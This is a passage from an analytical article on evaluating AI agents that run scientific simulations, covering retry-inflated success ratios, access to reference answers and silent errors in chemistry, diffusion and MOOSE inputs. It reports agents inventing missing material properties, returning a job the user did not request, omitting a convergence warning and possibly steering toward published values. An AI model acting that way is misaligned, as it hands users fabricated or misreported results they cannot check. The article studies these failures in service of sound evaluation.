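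The 77% is also higher than the 67.7% coverage. Coverage counts energies, and one setup can yield several. The 388 may also include setups where the agent stopped at a wrong solution. Of the 180 missing energies, a higher cap could have helped only with the 117 that hit it. Another 51 were incorrect solutions, nine converged without a usable identification, and three failed for other reasons.

Lee and Rondinelli write that 1,253 of the 2,459 jobs "successfully reproduced" their targets, after an average of 3.48 attempts per success. There were far fewer than 1,253 targets, so this number probably includes the failed jobs that preceded each success. Dividing it by 3.48 gives 360, which is close to the number of targets reproduced. If so, the average of 3.48 leaves out the jobs the agent ran on targets it never reproduced. When all the jobs are counted, the agent ran an average of 6.5 for each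 energy it reproduced.

### Matching by accident

An agent allowed to retry until its answer matches the reference will sometimes match by luck. Suppose wrong setups give energies spread evenly over a range of 2 eV, and any energy within 0.05 eV of the reference passes. Each wrong attempt then has a 5% chance of passing. Over eight independent wrong attempts, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, by the same formula used for pass@k.

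The 34% applies to targets for which the agent never finds the right setup. If it finds the right setup at once, it makes no further attempts, so an accidental match is unlikely. False matches therefore make up a larger share of the late successes. Under the 5% assumption, about 15 of the 210 matches on the first attempt would be accidental. By the eighth attempt, 123 difficult targets remained. Chance alone would produce about six matches among them, and the agent recorded nine.

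Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programming. They had language models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked that program with a more thorough set. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and a larger share of the programs that passed on them were wrong. Once they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for weak models it could be zero.

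The 5% is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on who or what does the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, cites a language model with a false-positive rate of 33.6% on mathematics problems. At that rate, eight independent attempts at a hopeless problem would almost certainly produce at least one false pass.

In quantum chemistry, a result can match the reference by accident. In the study by Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues, an agent calculated an excitation energy of 6.344 eV for furan, a small ring-shaped molecule, and the reference was 6.32 eV. The difference of 0.024 eV is almost the same as the average error in the replication test. But the agent had calculated a Rydberg state, while the reference was for an excitation within the ring. The agent reported a different state from the reference in three more of the 32 cases.

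However, luck cannot explain most of Lee and Rondinelli's results. Of the 378 reproduced energies, 201 were within 0.005 eV of the published value and 51 matched it exactly. If wrong energies were spread over 2 eV, one would land that close only 0.5% of the time, or about 4% of the time over eight attempts. Accidental matches are more plausible among the other 177.

### Whether the agent could see the answers

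In the baseline and decision tests, Lee and Rondinelli told the agent not to use anything it knew from QUEST. They could not erase what the model had learned in training, but errors averaging more than 0.3 eV suggest that the agent was not aiming for the published values.

In the replication test, the agent had access to the reference energies through the QUEST repository, the associated papers and their supplements. Loos and colleagues state that the repository contains all the data. The supplement to an earlier paper in the same project, *Assessing the Performances of CASPT2 and NEVPT2 for Vertical Excitation Energies* (Sarkar, Loos and colleagues, 2021), contains many of the active spaces, together with energies from the version of NEVPT2 that the agent used. An agent looking up the active spaces there would also have had those energies. Lee and Rondinelli do not report hiding the energies,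 nor do they say whether the agent compared its results with them before deciding to retry.

The replication test ruled out the crudest kind of fishing, in which the agent tries one active space after another until the energy happens to match. To pass, the agent had to reproduce the published active space and state averaging as well as the energy.

The requirement has two gaps. First, two active spaces can have the same numbers of electrons and orbitals, and even the same symmetries, but contain different orbitals, as Lee and Rondinelli warn. Second, they did not require an exact copy of the protocol in practice. They counted 56 energies for which the agent had weighted the states differently from the original calculations. These had a mean error of 0.045 eV, compared with 0.008 eV for 22 energies where the agent had corrected the weights.

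As with the leptoquark masses, it is acceptable for the agent to see the answer when the task is to recover a known one. The replication test shows that the agent can carry out a published procedure, often after several repairs, but not that it can tell a right answer from a wrong one when nobody has published the answer. The decision test, with coverage of 44.1% and an error of 0.339 eV, is a better guide to that ability.

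A successful replication also doesn't show that an energy is physically accurate, because it reproduces any errors in the original calculation. Sarkar and colleagues tested a closely related method, with active spaces chosen by experts, and found a mean error of 0.13 eV relative to more accurate calculations.

### Choices that depend on the result

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in research on people. A psychologist can choose which participants to exclude, which variables to compare and when to stop collecting data. *False-positive psychology* (2011) showed that researchers who make such choices freely and do not disclose them can present almost anything as statistically significant. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recounts that combining four of these practices raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 60%. *Flexibility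 in reaction time analysis* (Morís Fernández and Vadillo, 2020) found that combining several routine ways of cleaning the data could raise the rate to 17%.

This can happen without dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem can arise even when a researcher performs only one analysis, if the choice of analysis depended on the data. An agent that inspects its orbitals only when the energy looks wrong has the same problem, because it will keep every wrong setup whose energy happens to look right.

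The four checks protect against this because they apply to every calculation that converges. The ladder's rule about the literature is riskier. It calls for investigating strong disagreement with published results but not suspiciously good agreement, and in the replication test the published results included the answers.

Two studies provide some evidence on whether agents exploit this freedom. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents with different personas explored different sets of analysis choices. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The instruction had little effect on the estimates. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, changes well within the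 statistical uncertainty.

The later chemistry study offers mixed evidence on whether its agent worked toward published values. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues ran the agent four times on p-nitroaniline, and it looked up the literature on the molecule each time. The runs used different methods to choose orbitals and submitted between 7 and 20 jobs, yet their energies all fell between 4.943 and 4.948 eV. The published reference was 4.62 eV, and an agent trying to match it would not have stopped at least 0.32 eV away all four times. With naphthalene, however, the agent first found one state, then reinterpreted the symmetry labels in the literature and reported another state whose energy was closer to the reference. The paper does not say that the reference value prompted the switch, but a reader would want to know whether it did.

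Disclosure removes part of the problem. Lee and Rondinelli report their total number of jobs, their cap and the number of targets that failed, which is more than the psychologists in these examples would have disclosed. Psychologists also use preregistration, committing to a plan before they see the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this works poorly when anyone can run a language model privately before registering the plan. An easier solution for a simulation benchmark is for the evaluator to supply the setup and withhold the energies until the agent has submitted its answer, as with an undisclosed leptoquark mass.

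### When to stop

A cap limits the resources used for retries, but it does not define when an answer is good enough. Lee and Rondinelli's policy discourages giving up early. If the same failure recurs, the agent must assume that its last fix was wrong, not that the molecule is too difficult. It may stop without an answer only if it has used up its attempts, found a conflict with the literature that it cannot explain, suspects corrupted data, or faces a computing failure outside the ladder's scope.

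This policy made sense for the first few attempts, but later attempts succeeded less often. The first attempt resolved 42% of all targets, and the eighth resolved 7% of those still open. Publishing the successes at each attempt, as Lee and Rondinelli do, lets readers apply their own stricter cap on attempts. Spot checks should focus on the late successes, where false matches are most likely.

Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that before each job an agent should state which uncertainty the job will resolve and what evidence would justify stopping. Their agent came close to this with pyridine. CASSCF put one excited state 0.178 eV below another, and the agent's own rule was to pursue the lower one. Before it had either final energy, it decided to run the NEVPT2 correction for both. The correction reversed the order, and the agent reported the state that was now lower. Because it had planned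 the comparison in advance, the switch does not look like a search for a better number.

### Success ratios from two other studies

In *PDE-Agents*, Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026) built agents that set up simulations of heat flow. They report 97.8% overall success and 85.4% success at the first try, and describe the difference as the benefit of retrying, but the two figures count different things. The 97.8% is 1,339 out of 1,369 solver launches, and 805 of those launches came from a script that swept through preset parameters. The 85.4% is a share of the tasks given to agents, of which the paper lists 421. Another 10.3% of tasks succeeded after a retry and 4.3% failed without being retried, so 95.7% of tasks succeeded.

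The logging software had copied the latest run number to every step of a task, so a task with three attempts looked the same as a task with one. Adhikari and colleagues therefore counted the retries from the tool calls.

Retries also affect the controlled comparison by Adhikari and colleagues. In one version of the system, the agent had to consult a database of material properties before each simulation. In an early test, this version failed 12 of 50 tasks, a success ratio of 76%. The researchers then added an automatic restart for runs that ended early without a simulation, and the failures fell to three, which gives the published ratio of 94%. Two of the three failures occurred because the agent used up its 25-step limit before starting the solver.

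Success in this study means only that the simulation finished. The researchers invented three materials, listed their properties only in a database, and gave ten tasks about them to an agent that could not access it. The agent made up the properties and completed all ten tasks. In one case, its value for thermal conductivity was 2,080 times too low, and the calculated maximum temperature was wrong by 949 kelvin. In others, the final temperatures were still correct, because the steady temperature inside a uniform material with no heat source does not depend on its conductivity when the temperatures at its edges are fixed. A grader who checked only the temperatures in those cases would have missed the made-up properties.

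Sochat and Milroy (2026) tested a narrower task in *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*. Their agent received 432 differently worded requests to run the same simulation in LAMMPS, a program that calculates the motion of atoms. It had to translate each request into a command, submit the job to a computing cluster, check that it had started properly and return the job's ID. It had up to ten attempts. In 423 cases (97.9%), the job finished in about the same time as a manually submitted one.

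| Figure | What it counts | Retries |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry, 42% | Setups reproduced | First attempt only |
| Quantum chemistry, 77% | Setups within the cap | Up to eight attempts |
| Quantum chemistry, 67.7% | Energies reproduced | Up to eight attempts |
| Heat flow, 85.4% | Agent tasks | First launch only |
| Heat flow, 97.8% | Solver launches | Each launch counts separately |
| Job dispatch, 97.9% | Requests that led to a finished job | Up to ten attempts |

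Sochat and Milroy give two accounts of the nine failures. In the first, three had faulty commands and the other six requested too few processors and timed out. In the second, two were the agent's fault and seven came from errors in the cluster's job manager. Timeouts might appear in the records as job manager errors, which would explain most of the difference, but the paper does not say so.

The first account includes a mistake that is possible only when an agent retries. The user requested 320 processes on five machines. After an initial submission ran into trouble, the agent apparently tried a small test on one machine, with 5 or 64 processes, and then reported the test's ID as the result. The researchers noticed because the test was too small for the work and timed out. With an easier simulation, the test might have finished, and the agent would have returned a completed job that the user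 had not requested.

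## Plausible lithium diffusion values from faulty runs

Sochat and Milroy would not have noticed that their agent had returned the wrong job if that job had not timed out. Park and colleagues studied mistakes that give no such warning. They built Paimon, a team of agents that runs molecular simulations, and had it calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery's liquid electrolyte. In one test, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage reported a wrong value that was within a factor of two of the right one.

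In Paimon, one agent plans the simulation from a written expert procedure and assigns subtasks to other agents, each of which operates one piece of software. PACKMOL packs molecules into a box, LAMMPS calculates how the atoms move, and Freud analyses the movement.

### From moving atoms to a diffusivity

LAMMPS uses a method called molecular dynamics. The program works out the force on each atom, uses Newton's laws to move every atom a tiny distance, and repeats the cycle. The time between updates is the time step, usually about one femtosecond (fs), or a millionth of a billionth of a second. The main lithium simulation covers 1.1 nanoseconds in steps of 1 fs, so the cycle runs 1.1 million times. The forces come from SevenNet-0, a neural network trained on DFT calculations.

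*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 molecular dynamics problems, lists four conditions for a physically valid simulation. The time step must be short enough to follow the fastest vibration, the force model must suit the material, the temperature and pressure controls must match the intended conditions, and the analysis must suit the quantity being calculated. A simulation that breaks any of these conditions can still finish without an error message.

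To measure diffusion, the program records how far the lithium ions have travelled from their starting points. Their mean-squared displacement (MSD) after time t is

MSD(t) = (1/N) Σ |r_i(t) − r_i(0)|²,

where N is the number of lithium ions and r_i(t) is the position of ion i. Ions in a liquid wander at random and often double back, so over long times the MSD grows in proportion to t. In three dimensions it approaches a line with slope 6D, where D is the diffusivity. The agent fits a straight line to the MSD and divides the slope by six.

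### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues call errors loud if they are apparent, silent if they are hidden, and benign if they depart from the instructions without materially changing the physics. A loud error need not crash the simulation. For example, setting the temperature to 3,000 kelvin instead of 300 gives an obviously unphysical result.

A wrong time step can slow a simulation, corrupt its results, or crash it. If the user requests 2 fs, a run at 1 fs takes twice as many steps but the physics is sound. A run at 3 fs finishes with the wrong thermodynamics, and a run at 10 fs crashes immediately. The 3 fs error does the most harm, even though 10 fs is much further from what the user requested.

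The right time step also depends on the rest of the setup. Paimon's lithium procedure comes mainly from *Application of pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potential for physicochemical simulation* by Ju, You and colleagues (2025). In the first stage, they gave hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, three times as heavy, to keep the simulation stable at 2 fs. They then restored the normal mass and halved the time step. A grader who finds "2 fs" in a script can't tell whether it is right without checking the masses.

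### One wrong option in 99 scripts

Park and colleagues first tested the LAMMPS agent by itself. They gave it instructions for a simulation, collected the script it submitted, and repeated this 100 times for most versions of the agent. A language model graded every script against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step was 1 fs.

The basic version of the agent used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and could search the LAMMPS manual. When it was asked to compute the MSD of lithium ions, one of its 100 scripts passed, and the other 99 all contained the same mistake.

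The instructions required the agent to remove the overall drift of the system, because every ion appears to diffuse if the whole liquid is drifting. But the agent confused this step with the "com" option in the command that computes the MSD. According to the LAMMPS manual page *compute msd command*, that option subtracts the drift of the selected group of atoms. The group here was the lithium ions alone, so LAMMPS subtracted part of the motion that the MSD should include. The agent only had to leave the option off, which is the default.

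If N ions move independently and each has a mean-squared displacement (MSD) of σ², the group's average position has an MSD of σ²/N. Subtracting the group's motion leaves σ²(1 − 1/N) for each ion, so the diffusivity comes out too low by a fraction 1/N. A 1,000-atom box of dimethyl carbonate with one mole of salt per kilogram holds about seven lithium ions, so a rough estimate is that the diffusivity would be 14% too low. The error would be easy to miss because the simulation would finish normally and the MSD would still rise in a straight line.

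The next version of the agent had an annotator, a larger model (GPT-5) that reads each manual page the agent retrieves and adds notes for the task. The pass rate rose to 66%, with GPT-5-mini still writing the scripts. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to the annotator spelling out what an expert would infer from the manuals, which are short and assume that the reader knows the field.

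In the thermal conductivity task, the agent had to record how the flow of heat through a material fluctuates. The pass rate was 42% for the basic version and 72% with the annotator. Adding a critic, two copies of GPT-5 that review the agent's work and can send it back, raised the rate to 95%. The most common failure was a missing option in the heat-flow command, and human graders traced every silent error they found in this task to it. The critic found the omission by comparing the script with the manual, then sent the script back for revision.

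The hardest task was to simulate copper atoms landing on a slab of tantalum nitride. No script from the basic version passed, but the pass rate rose to 19% with the annotator, 34% with the critic and 64% when the researchers replaced all the models with the stronger GPT-5.4. Most failures on this task were obvious. The agent chose an unsuitable region for the new atoms to appear in, because the manual describes regions on one page and gives the relevant restriction on another.

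Three experts also graded 50 of the scripts by running the simulations, without seeing the checklist or the automatic grades. They agreed with the automatic grader on all 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 93% to 100%. The agreement applies to three tasks that already had a suitable checklist. Nine copper scripts used a command the checklist did not cover, so people had to grade them by hand.

The experts' grades separate silent errors from loud ones, which the pass rates do not. All five lithium scripts they examined from the basic version contained silent errors. Of the five copper scripts from the strongest version, two had loud errors and none had silent ones. A user would see the two copper simulations crash and know to try again, but would have no such warning that the five believable lithium diffusivities were wrong.

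### Gates in place of simulations

Writing a correct LAMMPS script is only part of the job, so Park and colleagues tested the whole team of agents by having it calculate lithium diffusivity from a short request that named the liquid, the salt concentration and the conditions. One complete simulation takes about twelve GPU-hours, so the 1,600 runs they wanted would have taken about 19,200 GPU-hours, or more than two years on a single GPU.

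They therefore simulated each liquid correctly in advance and divided the workflow into five stages, with a gate after each one. The agents prepare a stage as usual. If their work passes the gate, they receive the stored output from the correct simulation and continue from there. Otherwise, they cannot advance and the run counts as a failure at that stage.

| Stage | What the agents do | What the gate checks |
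|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Work out how many molecules of each kind to use, and build the box | Composition, box size, forces and spacing between lithium ions |
| Pre-equilibration | Let the liquid settle at constant pressure, with heavy hydrogen and 2 fs steps | The script |
| Equilibration | Continue with normal hydrogen and 1 fs steps | The script |
| Production | Choose a snapshot with close to the average density, and simulate at constant volume | The script, and the volume to within 0.001% |
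| Diffusivity | Fit the MSD and report D | D to within 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ cm²/s |

The last gate can be this strict because every run analyses the same stored simulation of its liquid. The prescribed analysis has only one right answer, so any deviation beyond the gate's tolerance means the agents made a mistake. A complete simulation can't be graded as strictly, because random motion makes diffusivities differ slightly even between correct simulations.

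The method doesn't test how agents deal with an unlucky simulation or one that needs more time. The rules count a fourth simulation job as a failure, so an agent that sensibly extended the production stage would fail. The gate stops early-stage mistakes before they reach the final answer, so the test can't show how large an error in the diffusivity they would have caused.

### Five stages multiply

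Park and colleagues added three aids to the basic system in turn:

- **File contract:** agents pass data to each other in a common format, with a written description of what the data mean.
- **Critic:** the two reviewing models check each subtask.
- **Episodic memory:** the agents receive the record of an earlier successful run on a different liquid.

The basic system passed all five gates in 29.7% of runs. With all three aids it passed in 74.7%, and in 90.0% when the researchers also let the models reason for longer. The 90.0% figure comes from 100 runs with one liquid and has a Wilson interval of 83% to 94%, while the other two come from 300 runs each.

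The file contract particularly improved the production stage, which Freud's agent starts by finding the snapshot whose density is closest to the average. In the basic system, the agent read LAMMPS's log files directly, and sometimes misunderstood their layout and chose the wrong snapshot. The simulation would then have run at the wrong density without any error message. In the solvent acetonitrile, for example, Ju and colleagues say that a density decrease of 0.1 grams per cubic centimetre can double the diffusivity. Among runs that reached the production gate, the share that passed rose by about 30 percentage points with the file contract.

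The overall success ratio is the product of five such shares:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where p_i is the share of runs that pass stage i among those that reach it. If every stage has a 95% pass rate, only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of runs succeed. Working backwards, an overall rate of 74.7% corresponds to an average of about 94% per stage, and 90.0% to about 98%. If a workflow had ten stages with the same averages, it would succeed 56% of the time at the lower rate and 81% at the higher one.

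A success ratio from a short workflow is therefore weak evidence about a longer one. Park and colleagues conclude that stronger models will not make aids such as the critic redundant, because stronger models and aids both extend the length of task that an agent can complete reliably. Their data support this for five-stage tasks, where each helped. But a much stronger model might pass nearly every stage unaided, and the test with 2025 models can't rule that out.

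### Wrong values within a factor of two

Every run that reaches the last gate has a correct simulation to analyse. Even so, without the critic, 17.8% of these runs reported a diffusivity that was wrong but within a factor of two of the reference. The share fell to 7.5% with the critic.

A grader who accepted any value within a factor of two would have passed all of these runs and missed most of the critic's benefit. The pass rate at the last gate rose by 14.8 percentage points with the critic, and 10.3 of those points came from fewer wrong values in this range.

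A tolerance of a factor of two is generous, but a stricter one would not solve the problem for complete simulations. If correct runs scatter around the true diffusivity with a standard deviation of 20%, a run with the "com" mistake, which is 14% too low, would look normal. A grader can catch the mistake in a single run by reading the script, which takes minutes. Averaging many runs would also reveal the bias eventually, but each run takes twelve GPU-hours, and the grader would already need to know the true value.

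The 17.8% also leaves out silent errors from the first four stages. In normal use, an agent that chose the wrong snapshot would carry on and report a diffusivity, and some of those values would be plausible too.

Mistakes in the analysis are not unique to Paimon. Kumar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked only for the final quantities. Each model got 28% of the problems wrong.

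### Thirty complete simulations

Park and colleagues also did 30 runs without gates, ten for each of three liquids. These runs used the file contract and the critic but not the records of earlier runs. In another 30 runs, a single GPT-5 agent had all the tools, instructions and expert procedures.

| | Paimon | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with a plausible diffusivity | 30 | 29 |
| No loud or silent errors | 26 | 17 |
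| Silent errors | 4 | 12 |
| Loud errors | 0 | 1 |

Of Paimon's 26 good runs, 22 had no errors and four had benign ones. A grader who checked only whether each run finished with a plausible value would have scored the systems 30 and 29 and found no real difference. The systems differed more in silent errors, with 4 against 12. If both had the same underlying rate of silent errors, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

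The comparison does not show that teams of agents are better. Park and colleagues point out that they did not look for the best possible single agent, and theirs used only 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens as Paimon. It also lacked the critic's reviews, which may explain much of the gap. They did find the single agent's runs harder to grade, because they had to read one long transcript instead of a separate record for each subtask, as with Paimon.

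Paimon's own error rate is also uncertain, because four silent errors in 30 runs give a Wilson interval of 5% to 30%. Park and colleagues caution that they have measured end-to-end reliability only for this one kind of calculation.

Paimon's good runs gave diffusivities in the same range as those of Ju and colleagues. As with the quantum-chemistry replication, this match doesn't show that the values are right for a real battery. The reference values also come from simulations, run with SevenNet-0, which Ju and colleagues found overestimates the density of these liquids. Four researchers also worked on both papers.

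Newer models do not necessarily make fewer silent errors. Kumar and colleagues tested four models and found that wrong answers from error-free simulations made up 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38% of GPT 5.5's, compared with 6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 1% of Qwen 3.8 27B's. The weaker models usually failed before they had a result to report.

The stronger models solved far more problems than the weaker ones, but they also gave users more wrong answers without any error message. The stronger models' average scores were 0.49 and 0.44 out of 1, so they failed to solve at least half of the problems. Wrong answers from error-free runs therefore affected at least 11% of all problems for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GPT 5.5, compared with at most 6% and 1% for the weaker models. Fewer mistakes of other kinds therefore can't fully explain why these answers made up a larger share of the stronger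 models' failures.

### A missing warning

One of Paimon's four silent errors was an omission from the final message. The expert procedure uses R² to test whether the simulation was long enough. R² measures how closely the MSD follows the fitted line and equals 1 for a perfect fit. If it is below 0.97, the agents should extend the simulation by a nanosecond.

In seven of the 30 runs, R² fell slightly short. The agents extended the simulation in three of these and reported a converged value. In another three, they reported the unconverged value but warned that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer simulation. In the remaining run, they reported it without a warning.

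Park and colleagues count the three runs with warnings as benign errors and the run without a warning as a silent error. They judge severity by the effect on the user, and a user who reads the warning knows not to rely on the number. A user could not distinguish the benign errors from the silent one by the numbers alone.

This is a reasonable way to grade an answer that a person will read. It is less suitable if another program collects the diffusivities from hundreds of runs and discards the accompanying text. A stricter grader could require agents to extend the simulation whenever the procedure calls for it, which would cut the number of acceptable Paimon runs from 26 to 23.

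The user's request for a "quick" simulation may have contributed, since the planning agent cited that word. A human assistant might also have hesitated between the request for speed and the rule about convergence. The researchers suggest that clearer instructions about what to report would reduce the variation. A fixed rule in the software could go further by attaching R² to every reported diffusivity.

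### When agreement is evidence

Park and colleagues compare their agents' varying decisions with those of human researchers. In *Round Robin Study* (Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues, 2017), five research groups used eight simulation programs to calculate the density and energy of four simple liquids. The groups all had the same 24 tasks and force models.

The first results differed enormously, mostly because of input errors and miscommunication. For about six months, a coordinator told each group which of its results were outliers, and the groups checked their inputs and tried again. In the examples the paper discusses in detail, the final densities agreed to within 0.2% to 0.6% for the simpler models. The spread was still usually larger than the statistical uncertainty. When the model also allowed chemical bonds to stretch, the densities of one liquid varied by up to 4.9% either side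 of the average.

Researchers can get closely matching results when they start from the same files. Kumar and colleagues gave five researchers the structures and the files that describe the molecules, and asked them to reproduce 95 quantities from their benchmark. All 95 results matched within the benchmark's tolerance. In *Achieving Reproducibility and Replicability of Molecular Dynamics and Monte Carlo Simulations*, Craven, Singh and colleagues (2025) followed up the 2017 study and obtained consistent densities from different programs by setting them all up with one software package.

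The parallel with human researchers fits the convergence rule, where the instructions left room for different decisions, better than it fits the "com" mistake, where the agent misunderstood specific instructions in the same way 99 times. Repeating the run would have made a researcher increasingly confident in the wrong method, and a majority vote would have chosen it.

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) shows the same problem on a larger scale. Sixteen copies of an agent each had a week to search a database of 12,499 porous materials for the one that could store and release the most methane. They used different strategies, and the reported number of materials they screened ranged from 106 to 5,006. Yet 15 of the 16 chose the same copper compound, with storage values between 206.7 and 207.2 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre,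 a difference smaller than the uncertainty of the simulations.

The database entry was wrong. In the real compound, negatively charged ions sit between the layers, but whoever prepared the entry had removed them along with the solvent, so the simulation treated the resulting gaps as room for methane. The one agent that named a different material had never examined the entry.

Park and colleagues write that inspecting the simulation script is the only way to catch a silent error, but in Kim's experiment the fault was in the structure file, so even a perfect script would have given the wrong answer. A milder case occurred when Paimon simulated a solid battery material. The structure lacked the real crystal's disorder among negative ions, and the agents corrected it after the user pointed this out.

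The human groups in the 2017 study used different programs and prepared their own inputs, so comparing results exposed many of their errors. Kim's agents shared a database, a simulation method and a language model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence. Kim also required half of the agents to reproduce their best result before reporting it. All eight did so, and seven reproduced the value for the faulty entry.

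At least ten agents noted something odd about the compound, such as its very low density or exposed copper atoms, but used these features to explain its excellent performance. One agent calculated that the copper atoms carried a total charge of +8, which should have revealed that the negative ions were missing, but it then balanced the charge with negative groups that were not in the file.

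## Simulation inputs that run but describe the wrong problem

Park and colleagues relied on reading scripts to find silent errors. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of reading for one simulator. They gave three language models the same 220 requests and examined the input files the models wrote. Of the files that ran, between 41% and 60% described a different problem from the one requested.

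### From a request to an input file

The simulator is MOOSE, an open-source program from Idaho National Laboratory that engineers use to simulate heat, flow and stress, including in nuclear reactors. One of the 220 requests describes a substance spreading through a square one metre on each side, with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s. The concentration stays at zero on the left edge, one mole per square metre per second enters through the right edge, and nothing crosses the other two edges. The square starts empty, and the user wants to simulate the first two seconds.

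The concentration c obeys the diffusion equation, ∂c/∂t = ∇·(D∇c), where D is the diffusivity. MOOSE solves an integrated form of this equation. Multiplying by a test function ψ, integrating over the square and applying integration by parts gives

∫ ψ ∂c/∂t dA + ∫ D ∇ψ·∇c dA − ∫ ψ q ds = 0,

where q is the incoming flux and the last integral runs along the right edge. The program looks for a c that satisfies this for every ψ that is zero on the left edge. Each integral has its own entry in the input file. The MOOSE term for an entry that adds an integral over the interior is a kernel.

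| Part of the request | Mathematical form | Entry in the input file |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusivity of 0.1 | ∫ D ∇ψ·∇c dA | Diffusion kernel and its coefficient |
| Change over two seconds | ∫ ψ ∂c/∂t dA | Time-derivative kernel, time-dependent solver, end time |
| Left edge at zero | c = 0 | Fixed-value boundary condition |
| Flux through the right edge | ∫ ψ q ds | Flux boundary condition |
| Insulated top and bottom | No term | None needed |
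| Empty at the start | c = 0 at t = 0 | None needed, because zero is the default |

MOOSE has several diffusion kernels. The simplest one has no coefficient, which is equivalent to setting the diffusion coefficient D to 1. If a model picks that kernel by mistake, every entry in the file is still valid, the solver converges, and the concentration rises smoothly from left to right. But after two seconds the concentration at the right edge is only 0.99 moles per cubic metre, instead of the correct 5.04. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in a heat-flow problem. Its file had a diffusion coefficient of 1, although its summary of the request gave 30.

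A missing entry may not cause an error either. MOOSE treats an edge without a boundary condition as insulated, so a file that omits a condition still fully describes a problem, but a different one. Song and colleagues give five faulty versions of a problem about diffusion around a hole. In one, the wall of the hole absorbs the substance when it should be insulated. The other four have, respectively, no source, a uniform diffusivity, a steady state instead of change over time, and the wrong starting concentration. All five simulations converge to plausible results.

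### Working back from the file to the equations

Because each kernel adds a known term, a program can reconstruct the equations from the file. The verifier that Song and colleagues wrote does this in four steps:

1. It looks up each kernel in a table of 130 types and records the kind of term, the variable, the coefficient and the region where the term applies. If the coefficient comes from a material property, it looks that up too. It also records the boundary and initial conditions, the domain, the time interval and whether the problem changes over time.
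2. It removes differences of style. For example, it adds up a diffusion term that someone has split in two, and drops a zero-flux condition on an edge that would be insulated anyway.
3. It pairs each item with its counterpart in a reference specification. For the benchmark, the verifier extracts this specification from an expert's input file in the same way.
4. It compares the pairs. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

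A check counts as violated if the verifier recovered both values and they differ, or if an item is missing or extra and nothing else in the file could account for it. A check is unresolved if the verifier could not recover a value, recognise an entry, or match the variables. Formulas written differently also count as unresolved, because the verifier does no algebra.

The verifier reported two violations in GPT-5.4's heat-flow file: the coefficient of 1 and a source term that should have depended on temperature. It listed four more checks as unresolved, three of them about a boundary condition whose type was missing from its table.

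A file fails if it violates any check, and passes only if it satisfies every check and the verifier recognises everything in it. The verifier never runs the simulation or uses a language model.

To test the verifier, Song and colleagues altered the expert files in 2,275 ways. In 962 cases they changed only the form, for example by renaming a variable, and the verifier's verdict stayed the same every time. A simple comparison of entries and values would have flagged 742 of these harmless changes. In the other 1,313 cases they changed the physics, for example by doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation from the remaining 18.

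The verifier uses the same table for both specifications, so an error in the table could affect both and go unnoticed. Song and colleagues therefore ran a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 files with harmless changes gave the original solution, and 75 of the 80 comparable files with changed physics gave a different one.

Some of the expert reference files contained the kind of error that the study was designed to find. In MOOSE, a positive reaction coefficient means that the reaction uses up the substance, and 34 of the 220 files (about 15%) had a reaction with the wrong sign. All the published results use the corrected files.

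### Files that ran and files that matched the request

| Model | All checks satisfied | Unresolved only | Violation | Ran, out of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) | 91 |
| GPT-6 Sol* | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) | 143 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra* | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) | 133 |

*These models wrote a specification of the request before writing the input file, and ordinary code then corrected parameter names. Percentages are shares of the files that ran.

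For the first three models, 14% to 27% of all cases both ran and satisfied every check. The definition of "ran" is lenient, since a file qualifies if MOOSE starts solving before the first error or shows no error within two seconds. Counting only files that ran to completion changes little, since 39% to 56% of them had a violation.

Most of the violations concern the physics. Of the 180 violating files from the first three models, 173 had a wrong term, coefficient, material, boundary condition or initial condition. In the other seven, only the domain or time interval was wrong. Coefficients were wrong in 104 files, even though the models' prompt included instructions to copy every number exactly and never substitute 1.0.

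Execution success can be misleading, as the two newer models show. GPT-6 Sol's files ran in 65% of cases and GPT-6.1 Terra's in 60%, so a benchmark that only tested whether the files ran would put Sol slightly ahead. But Terra satisfied every check in 75 cases, about twice as many as Sol's 37.

The models behind these rates wrote each file in one attempt and could not run it, and the GPT models had reasoning turned off. An agent that reasons and retries would probably do better. But running the simulation would not by itself reveal these errors, because the files already run.

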